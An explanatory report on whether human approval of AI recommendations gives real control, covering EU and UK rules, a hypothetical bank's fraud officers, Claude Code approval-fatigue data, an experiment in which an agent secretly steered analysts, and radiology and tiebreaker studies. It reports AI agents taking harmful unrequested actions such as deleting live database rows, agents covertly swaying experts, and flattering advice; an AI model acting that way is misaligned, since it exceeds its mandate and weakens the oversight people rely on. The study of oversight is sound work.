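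Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a more independent reviewer. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee says the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Its findings don't bind the government or the courts. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

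### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on those who build and use high-risk systems, whereas the GDPR gives rights to the people affected by decisions. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations using the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

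Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, unless the system is used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum and the requirement is disproportionate under the law. For other systems, a deployer could satisfy Article 14 by having a person on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene.

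These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules that year, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules may not apply to the invented bank at all, because the Annex III entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

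The Act and the ICO's draft cover some of the five conditions much better than others:

| Condition | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | ICO's 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Required | Required |
| Authority to refuse | Required | Required |
| Enough time | Not mentioned, but overseers must have "necessary support" | Not mentioned, but review must come before the decision takes effect |
| Information from outside the AI | Not mentioned | Reviewers must consider the data behind the decision, which may all come from the same system |
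| No penalty for disagreeing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

An organisation can document competence and authority with a training certificate and a job description. Time and incentives depend on workloads and bonuses, which are harder to regulate and cost more to change. The ICO came closest to addressing these in its older guidance, where it told organisations to give staff appropriate incentives and support to override an AI.

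### Officials who sign

Public officials in the UK may also have a duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this duty, known as the Tameside duty, in a 1976 case before the House of Lords, then the highest court. The education secretary had ordered the newly elected council in Tameside to carry out its predecessor's plan to end selective schooling, and the court ruled against him.

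A council officer might sign an AI's recommendation to refuse housing to a homeless applicant when the recommendation omits the applicant's disability and the officer doesn't ask about it. A court might then find that the council failed to make reasonable inquiries, and the refusal could be unlawful even if the officer had full authority and sincerely agreed with the AI. This duty to inquire would go further than the data protection rules, because it covers what the officer should have found out, whether or not it was in the system.

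The duty doesn't bind private companies such as the bank. Courts let officials decide how much inquiry a case needs, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A council could point out that officials have always relied on summaries from junior staff. That comparison is weaker if nobody can explain what the AI left out, since an official can question a colleague about a summary.

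### Does approval bring control and responsibility?

Organisations often defend an approval step with a short argument: a person approves, so the decision is under control and someone is responsible. Written out in full, it needs several more claims:

1. A person approves every recommendation before it takes effect.
2. Anyone who approves a recommendation could have refused it.
3. People who can refuse will usually notice when a recommendation is wrong.
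4. Therefore, a person controls the decision.
5. Whoever controls a decision is responsible for it.
6. Therefore, someone is responsible.

It is easy to check whether a person approves every recommendation, but whether they could have refused depends on the conditions above. The airline staff Aloisi describes show that a person's presence is weak evidence that they could have refused. Giving people permission to refuse also doesn't ensure that they will notice errors.

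As Crick recounts, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that many assume people have abilities that, on the evidence, they don't reliably have. Green also warns that such policies can give false reassurance about flawed systems.

The bank's figures show how false reassurance could do harm. Its current AI makes 100 wrong recommendations per 1,000, and the officer misses 40 of them. Suppose the directors, reassured by her review, switch to a cheaper AI that makes 300 wrong recommendations per 1,000. If she still misses 40% of them, the bank will wrongly freeze 120 accounts, more than the 100 it would have frozen with the current AI and no officer.

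One reply to Green is that a check can be useful without being perfect. As long as the bank keeps its current AI, the officer spares 60 innocent customers, which may well justify her salary and the 45 frauds she lets through. This reply is good when an organisation has measured how many of the AI's errors its reviewers catch. Experiments suggest it shouldn't assume the number is high. In a study that the EDPS cites, radiologists of all experience levels became markedly less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms.

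An organisation may also keep a person in the process for reasons other than catching errors. Crick cites *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes several roles, including justifying a decision, slowing a process down and acting as an interface between the system and the people it affects. A customer with a frozen account may want an officer to hear her explanation, even if the officer is no better than the AI at spotting fraud. An organisation that keeps a person for this purpose shouldn't also count that person as protection against the AI's mistakes.

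Green would shift the burden to institutions rather than simply remove people. An institution would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to democratic review. A private bank has no electorate to consult, but it could adopt the evidence requirement. Before relying on its officers, it could give them past cases with known outcomes and count the wrong freezes they approve.

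Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, challenges the idea that a person who approves a decision is therefore responsible for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash. But while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the blame falls on a person who had little control over what happened. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, she argues, attention to the operators' mistakes obscured how the systems' design had contributed.

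The same could easily happen at the bank. A manager sets a target of two minutes per file, the officer approves a wrong freeze, and a family loses its home. The bank blames the officer and dismisses her but keeps both the AI and the target, so the next officer will make the same mistake.

There is a fair case for naming an approver, since otherwise nobody would take the blame or have much reason to read the file carefully. But that doesn't justify holding the approver responsible for conditions that other people set. The ICO acknowledges this in its older guidance, where it expects senior leaders and data scientists, as well as reviewers, to help make human input meaningful. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whom Crick also cites, require that a system's behaviour be traceable to people who can understand their role in it and bear responsibility for the consequences.

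If the bank has named an executive as well as the officer, it can divide the blame by what each could have known and changed. The wrong freeze is the officer's mistake if the customer's new address was on her screen and she had time to read it, but the executive's mistake if the address was in a system that she couldn't open or had no time to search.

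## How often people approve what they should reject

Three fraud officers at the invented bank approve the same recommendation to freeze an account, and the bank's log shows three identical approvals. Priya opens the transaction history, sees that the money is going to an account created yesterday, and agrees that it looks like fraud. Tom clicks "approve" without opening anything. Ines first thinks the payment is a deposit on a flat, but the AI's explanation changes her mind.

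The officers would have disagreed if the AI had recommended leaving the account open. Priya would still have wanted to freeze it, because her reason came from the file. Tom would have left it open. Ines would probably have left it open too, but she would have believed that was right, because nothing would have challenged her first impression.

A high approval rate doesn't distinguish these three officers, because it mostly reflects how often the AI is right. Distinguishing them requires changing what the AI proposes and checking whether the officers' answers change. Anthropic published two experiments of this kind in 2026.

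### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" enough times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In March, users approved 93% of these prompts. By August, they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

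Neither figure proves that users were careless. Most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. The rise could mean that users paid less attention or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands. The figures also cover only the prompts that users saw. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

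To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Based on sampling error alone, the true rate could be roughly 12% to 16%.

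Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past auto mode, about 5%, so they would have added very little as a second line of defence. But the comparison omits false alarms. A check that blocked every command would catch all the unsafe ones but be useless, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the study.

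Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in the session.

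The testers also worked in a test environment and had no stake in the code. A developer whose own project might disappear could well read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default.

Anthropic's data from real use suggest that people with their own work at stake also let serious mistakes through. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who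 kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The same company found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command or change a file. The higher rate for plans suggests that users aren't agreeable by nature, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, because someone may reject a safe plan simply to get a different feature. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user usually has an opinion about that. An individual command arrives in the middle of other work and may be hard to read.

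An organisation could respond by asking for approval less often and at points where people have opinions to give. The bank's officer may barely glance at her fortieth file of the day but have strong views on whether a first payment to a letting agent should count as suspicious. She would still have to review the freezes, since a sensible policy can produce a wrong one. Anthropic likewise advises users to keep reviewing the high-stakes changes Claude makes to the systems that run a live service.

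### Preferences set by coin flip

Many professional decisions have no right answer, unlike the decision whether to approve a dangerous command. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to identify causes.

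The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend either rolling the programme out or discontinuing it. On the way they faced four analytical choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the options:

- whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs
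- whether to compare farms' results while adjusting for their differences, or to compare how much each group changed over time
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- whether to weight farms by how much they produce or count each one equally.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a programme raises yields by 10% but operating costs by 20%. It looks like a success when judged by yield per hectare, but yield per pound spent falls by about 8%.

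Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an account in the German trade press, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so analysts who ignored the agent would have chosen that option about half the time. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other one (86% versus 14%).

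In 77% of the decisions, the analyst saw the agent's preference before taking a position. Having people record a judgment first is meant to prevent this, but they may not stick to it. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent's preference differed, they switched 60% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the agent's effect on switching at 53 percentage points.

When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet they recalled most of their decisions accurately. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences, and that analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

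People also misjudge such influence when no AI is involved. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment. If a bank asked its officers how much they rely on the AI, their answers could be just as sincere and unreliable.

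### Why deference matters when neither option is wrong

Every option was defensible, so none of the analysts overrelied on the agent in the usual sense. Someone checking their work would have found no errors and might reasonably ask what harm the agent had done.

If the cooperative weights farms by production, a few large farms can determine the result, while counting each farm equally gives small farms more influence. An analyst who chooses between these methods is deciding whose results matter, which undermines the cooperative's right to make that decision. If asked for her reasons, she would give a good argument, but in most cases she would have argued for the other method if she had happened to choose it.

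Outside an experiment, no coin flip decides which side the agent takes, and its preferences may be the same for everyone. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without instructions to take a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten organisations might therefore each commission an analysis from a different person and get similar answers because all ten analysts used the same agent. The agreement would look like independent confirmation to anyone reading the reports.

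The evidence that the agent swayed the final recommendation is weaker. A fifth coin flip set which recommendation the agent favoured, and analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it. If the agent had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The agent also made analysts an estimated 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own results, but this estimate is even less certain (p = 0.110).

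The agent may have shaped the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier choices. This is plausible because the analytical choices determine what the evidence appears to show. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's randomly assigned preferences to predict what each analyst would recommend, and were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The analysis covered 50 people, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figure.

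The trial has other limits. It used a single task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026) points out in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that the task was also low-stakes and fairly neutral in its values, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. The agent also had instructions to take a side, which an ordinary agent doesn't. Anthropic was again studying its own product, but this result is awkward for a company that sells agents to professionals, so self-interest is a less likely explanation for it than for the auto mode figures.

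### Persuaded, or going along?

The trial doesn't show whether the analysts believed the agent or just went along with it. In 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like Tom's approval than Ines's. The analysts who switched sides look more like Ines, although some may have given in to save time. Analysts could have repeated the agent's arguments in either case, because someone who hasn't thought about a choice still needs a reason to write down.

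Chatbots change people's views much less in some settings than in others. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

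Kalla's participants already had an opinion and didn't need to decide anything, and the subject may seldom have come up. The analysts often had no opinion yet and needed one within the hour. An officer who opens a new file every ten minutes is much more like the analysts. She has no view of a customer she has never heard of, and the AI offers one immediately.

Persuasion can also be a sign that advice is working. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered them and tended to supply arguments for what they already favoured, but its advice was informative enough to move them, on average, away from their initial leanings. If Ines changed her mind because the AI pointed out that the payee's account was a day old, she was right to, provided she could confirm the account's age.

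*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's test of an AI agent that helps security analysts sort emails reported as attempted fraud. The agent arranged the queue and explained its verdicts. Analysts who had it were 77% more accurate than a control group and identified up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute. This is good evidence that the agent was useful, although Microsoft was testing its own product. It is weaker evidence that the analysts checked the agent's verdicts, because if an agent is more accurate than the people it advises, their results improve even if they accept every verdict. Only the cases where the agent was wrong can show whether the analysts would have caught its mistakes.

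### When radiologists disagree with an AI

Radiologists are a useful comparison because they are highly trained and can examine the image themselves. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI's findings on 650 chest scans with the radiologists' reports, and a specialist then reviewed the differences. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested radiologists on X-rays of children with a disease that makes bones brittle, and counted the cases in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI.

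In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists reading X-rays of injured patients could use an AI at their discretion. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* compared readers of different seniority in Singapore. The radiologists' record in disagreements varied enormously:

| Images | Disagreements with the AI | Radiologists right |
|---|---|---|
| Chest scans | 546 | 544 (99.6%) |
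| Children's X-rays | 86 | 76 (88%) |
| Injury X-rays | 144 | 68 (47%) |
| Mammograms, consultants | 319 | 145 (45%) |
| Mammograms, junior residents | 838 | 278 (33%) |

The figure for injury X-rays is calculated from the study's totals. Radiologists read 1,067 of 1,143 cases correctly and the AI alone read 1,075 correctly, so the AI must have been right in 76 of the 144 cases where they disagreed, and the radiologists in 68.

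The chest scan result is less impressive than it looks because the judge was another radiologist, who might share the original readers' habits. The study also compared the AI with finished reports and didn't test whether radiologists would resist its advice.

Reviewers can also be right whenever they disagree with the AI and still miss many of its errors. Suppose the bank's officer overrides only the ten most absurd recommendations each month. She could be right all ten times and still approve 90 wrong freezes. The children's X-ray figure has this weakness because its 86 cases include only those where most radiologists contradicted the AI. It leaves out any AI mistakes that most of them accepted.

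In the same study, radiologists agreed with each other more when they used the AI. Their agreement on whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the increase may be because the AI helped them all reach the correct answer. But people who see the same output can also make the same mistake, which would make a second approver less useful.

Some radiologists make the opposite error and give the AI too little weight. In the injury study, radiologists missed 57 fractures that the AI detected and found 37 that it missed. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was close to the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in an experiment that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information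 as independent, when both may rest on the same shadow in the image. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore make some of them perform worse.

### Why some reviewers catch more

Expertise helps, but it doesn't reliably prevent errors. In the Singapore study, even consultants were right in only 45% of their disagreements with the AI, compared with 33% for junior residents. Skilled people can also do worse with a computer aid. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers described by The Transmitter, the six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used one. Six is a small group, but the finding is a reason to test even the best reviewers.

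The frequency of errors probably also matters. The chest scan AI differed from the radiologists' reports in 84% of examinations, so anyone using it would constantly see reasons to check. Claude Code's users mostly see safe commands, and a user who approves hundreds of them gets little practice at refusing. The invented bank falls between the two, with about five wrong recommendations each working day.

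When important findings are rare, a reviewer can have high accuracy without finding any. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. It flagged 5,289 discrepancies, and an outside radiologist judged that only 47 of them were clinically relevant findings missing from the report. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would have been right 99.1% of the time and missed all 47.

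That radiologist spent an average of about three seconds on each case, not much longer than the Cigna doctors spent on each denial. But most of the flags were obviously false, so the radiologist could dismiss them instantly and spend longer on the rest. The Cigna doctors signed without opening the patients' files, so extra seconds on the same screen would not have helped them much. Review time is a useful warning sign, but it should be judged against the evidence the reviewer examined. The 47 includes only what one radiologist found, so any finding that he or she dismissed too quickly would be missing from it.

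How often reviewers approve what they should reject may depend more on what they can see than on speed. When an AI marks a fracture, a radiologist can look at the same bone and form a separate opinion. A person approving a command has to work out what it would do from a line of text. The bank's officer can compare a fraud warning with the transaction history, but the history won't show that the customer is moving house. Some of the analysts' choices couldn't be checked against data, because data on crop yields can't show whether a small farm should count as much as a large one.

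## Recording a person's judgment before the AI's is shown

Tom, the officer at the invented bank who approves freezes without opening the file, can do so because the AI has already given him an answer. The bank could hide that answer until he has entered his own. The procedure would have five steps:

1. The officer opens the file, which holds the customer's details and transaction history but no fraud warning or score.
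2. He enters "freeze" or "leave open", his confidence as a percentage, and a short reason.
3. The software locks the entry, so that he can't edit it to match what he sees next.
4. The AI's recommendation appears, with its reasons.
5. He makes the final decision and, if he has changed his mind, notes why.

A signature at the end records only what the officer decided after seeing the AI's recommendation, so it doesn't show whether the recommendation changed the officer's mind. If Priya would have frozen the account anyway and Ines first thought it should stay open, their signatures approving the freeze are still identical. A forced delay before the recommendation appears gives officers time to think, but it doesn't ensure that they use the time to consider the case, and it leaves no record of what they thought.

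Judging first could help because an officer can't anchor on a recommendation she hasn't seen, and she can't overlook a disagreement between her own answer and the AI's. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a clinic in Nairobi, describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. An alert from an AI tool that double-checks her work then recommended examining his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri had made her own diagnosis before the alert appeared, but the tool's trial in 16 clinics didn't test whether that order mattered.

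Judging first could also backfire. Officers may answer without reading the case, and one who typed "freeze" for every flagged account would be right 90% of the time. If the bank mixes in 200 unflagged accounts to hide the AI's view, and all 200 customers are innocent, typing "freeze" every time would be right only 75% of the time and would become easy to spot. An officer who does read carefully may commit to an answer and then defend it against a correct recommendation.

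### Defending an answer

Psychologists have studied this second danger in research on accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify one's views to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed that research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* to find out when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list studies in which accountability improved the calibration of people's probability estimates, and others in which it made people more defensive and more committed to a course of action they had already put a lot into.

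Timing explains part of the difference. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that accountability helps when people know about it before they decide but don't know what their audience thinks. When they know the audience's view, they may move towards it, sometimes without noticing.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these reactions by asking 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition fees. Some participants expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify their answers to another participant. The researchers described this other participant as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to a position.

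The results supported three predictions. People who knew the other participant's views shifted their own views towards them. People who didn't know, and hadn't yet committed themselves, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already committed spent most of their effort justifying their position.

A bank officer could go through the last two of these states on a single file. If she knows from the start that a manager may read her reasons, and she can't see the AI's view, she has to prepare for objections from either side. Once she has locked her answer and the AI has contradicted it, she has a position to defend. If the manager asks for reasons only after a freeze goes wrong, she already has a position to defend when she is asked, and she misses the benefit of preparing for objections before she decides.

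The accountable participants all knew before taking a position that they would have to justify it. Writing their thoughts first still made a difference, which suggests changing step two so that the officer notes the evidence on both sides before she chooses "freeze" or "leave open". The experiment is indirect evidence for this, because it measured how people reasoned about political questions that have no correct answer. More complex reasoning about a suspicious payment might not be more accurate.

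### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test of cognitive forcing with AI advice. The researchers showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

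Some participants worked without the AI, while others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
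|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think recovered about half of the accuracy they lost to wrong advice. Their overall accuracy barely changed, though, which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those questions, calculated from the table, was about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately, so forcing people to think replaced some overreliance with underreliance.

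The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment is evidence for making people pause, but it doesn't show that entering an answer works better than waiting. Participants also tended to prefer the designs in which they did worst when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that chooses a design by asking its staff might choose badly.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the image, while eight gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's.

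Those eight revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI initially disagreed, even though the AI was 94% accurate. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have been defending answers they had already committed to, although in a group of eight, a few stubborn individuals could produce the same result.

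Judging first reduced anchoring. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who had judged first reported it 65% of the time, against 71% for the others. On the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Their overall accuracy was 90%, against 91% for the others.

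Those overall figures aren't very informative, because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who answered "no" to everything would have been 93% accurate, better than either group. The form started with every answer set to "no", so a radiologist could have submitted a token judgment without changing any answers. A bank that adopts the procedure should use a form whose answers start blank.

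Both groups took an average of about 190 seconds per image, although recording a judgment first was expected to take longer. The groups may have spent the time differently, since people who see the AI's answers at the start have to evaluate them while they read the image.

### Two trials from 2026

More recent trials have also not found that judging first makes people more accurate overall. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases based on real patients and a customised version of GPT-4, which is now well out of date. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis.

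The gap between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

One possible reason is that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers. Physicians who judged first had to paste their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but 3% of the time when the AI had. The physicians' answers appear to have influenced the AI even though it was instructed to ignore them. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the person's answer from the AI as well.

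The heart-sound trial, published in November 2026, is even less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Half the participants made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the other half saw the recommendation first.

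The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, and then lowered its accuracy as the study went on. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Judging first made no significant difference overall. In the final block, participants who judged first got 52% right, and those who saw the AI first got 65% right. Since half the recordings were normal, someone could have scored about 50% by guessing.

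The trial is good evidence that judging first didn't protect these participants, but weak evidence that it harmed them. Although the difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037), the last block has only ten recordings per person, and scores varied widely. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true gap in that block could be anything from 27 points against judging first to 2 points in its favour. A real AI is also unlikely to be wrong every time.

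The accuracy of participants' first, unaided judgments didn't fall significantly from block to block, but their confidence in their own accuracy did, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. After seeing the AI's wrong recommendations, they gave up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

The veterinary radiologists kept their answers when they disagreed with an AI that was usually right, while the physicians deferred to one that was always wrong. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their everyday work. The physicians rated their skill at listening to hearts as moderate, and nearly half had no professional experience. The analysts who had taken a side before hearing the agent's preference fell in between, switching 60% of the time. Recording a person's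 judgment first preserves it but doesn't help them decide how much weight to give it.

The first judgments can still be useful to a manager. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. A manager comparing the first judgments with the AI's recommendations would probably have noticed more frequent disagreements and could have switched the system off.

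### Independent answers and a tiebreaker

If people handle disagreement with an AI badly, an organisation could have someone else resolve it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, also without advice, judges the case and settles it.

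They tested the idea on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers paired people's unaided answers by computer and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points in the pooled data.

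The two procedures differ only in how they resolve disagreements. Suppose people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The tiebreaker procedure is then right with probability

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases in which only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and the third covers cases in which only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. When a person receives advice instead, their chance of rejecting wrong advice replaces the last *h* in the second term, and their chance of accepting right advice replaces the last *h* in the third.

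People were good at the first of these and bad at the second. They rejected 80% of wrong advice that contradicted them but accepted only 34% of right advice that did. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but ruled against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. For every 100 cases, this works out roughly as follows:

| Who was right | Disagreements | Correct after advice | Correct after a tiebreak |
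|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| The person | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

The tiebreaker's advantage comes entirely from the more common cases in which the AI is right. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so the second person tends to make the same mistake.

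Berger and colleagues explain the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here, the signal is correct advice. People accepted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 20% of the incorrect advice. By the standard formulas, their ability to tell the two apart was about 0.43, where zero means no ability. Their bias was about 0.63, and a positive number means a tendency to reject advice.

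Someone equally able to recognise good advice, but with no bias against the AI, would accept about 59% of the correct advice and 41% of the incorrect. In the table, that would raise the number of correct answers after advice from 17.5 to about 20, still short of the tiebreaker's 21. Encouraging people to trust the AI more would therefore recover much of the loss in these datasets, but to recover the rest they would also need to get better at recognising good advice. Explanations from the AI didn't reliably help with that. The tiebreaker procedure still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its answer.

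The procedure fails when people are bad at the task. It did worse than explained advice in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, which unaided people did correctly only 51% of the time. It also costs more, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker. An organisation can get more for this money by saving its best people for the disagreements. Cases that began with a low performer were decided 17 percentage points more accurately when a high performer broke the ties than when the low performer received AI advice.

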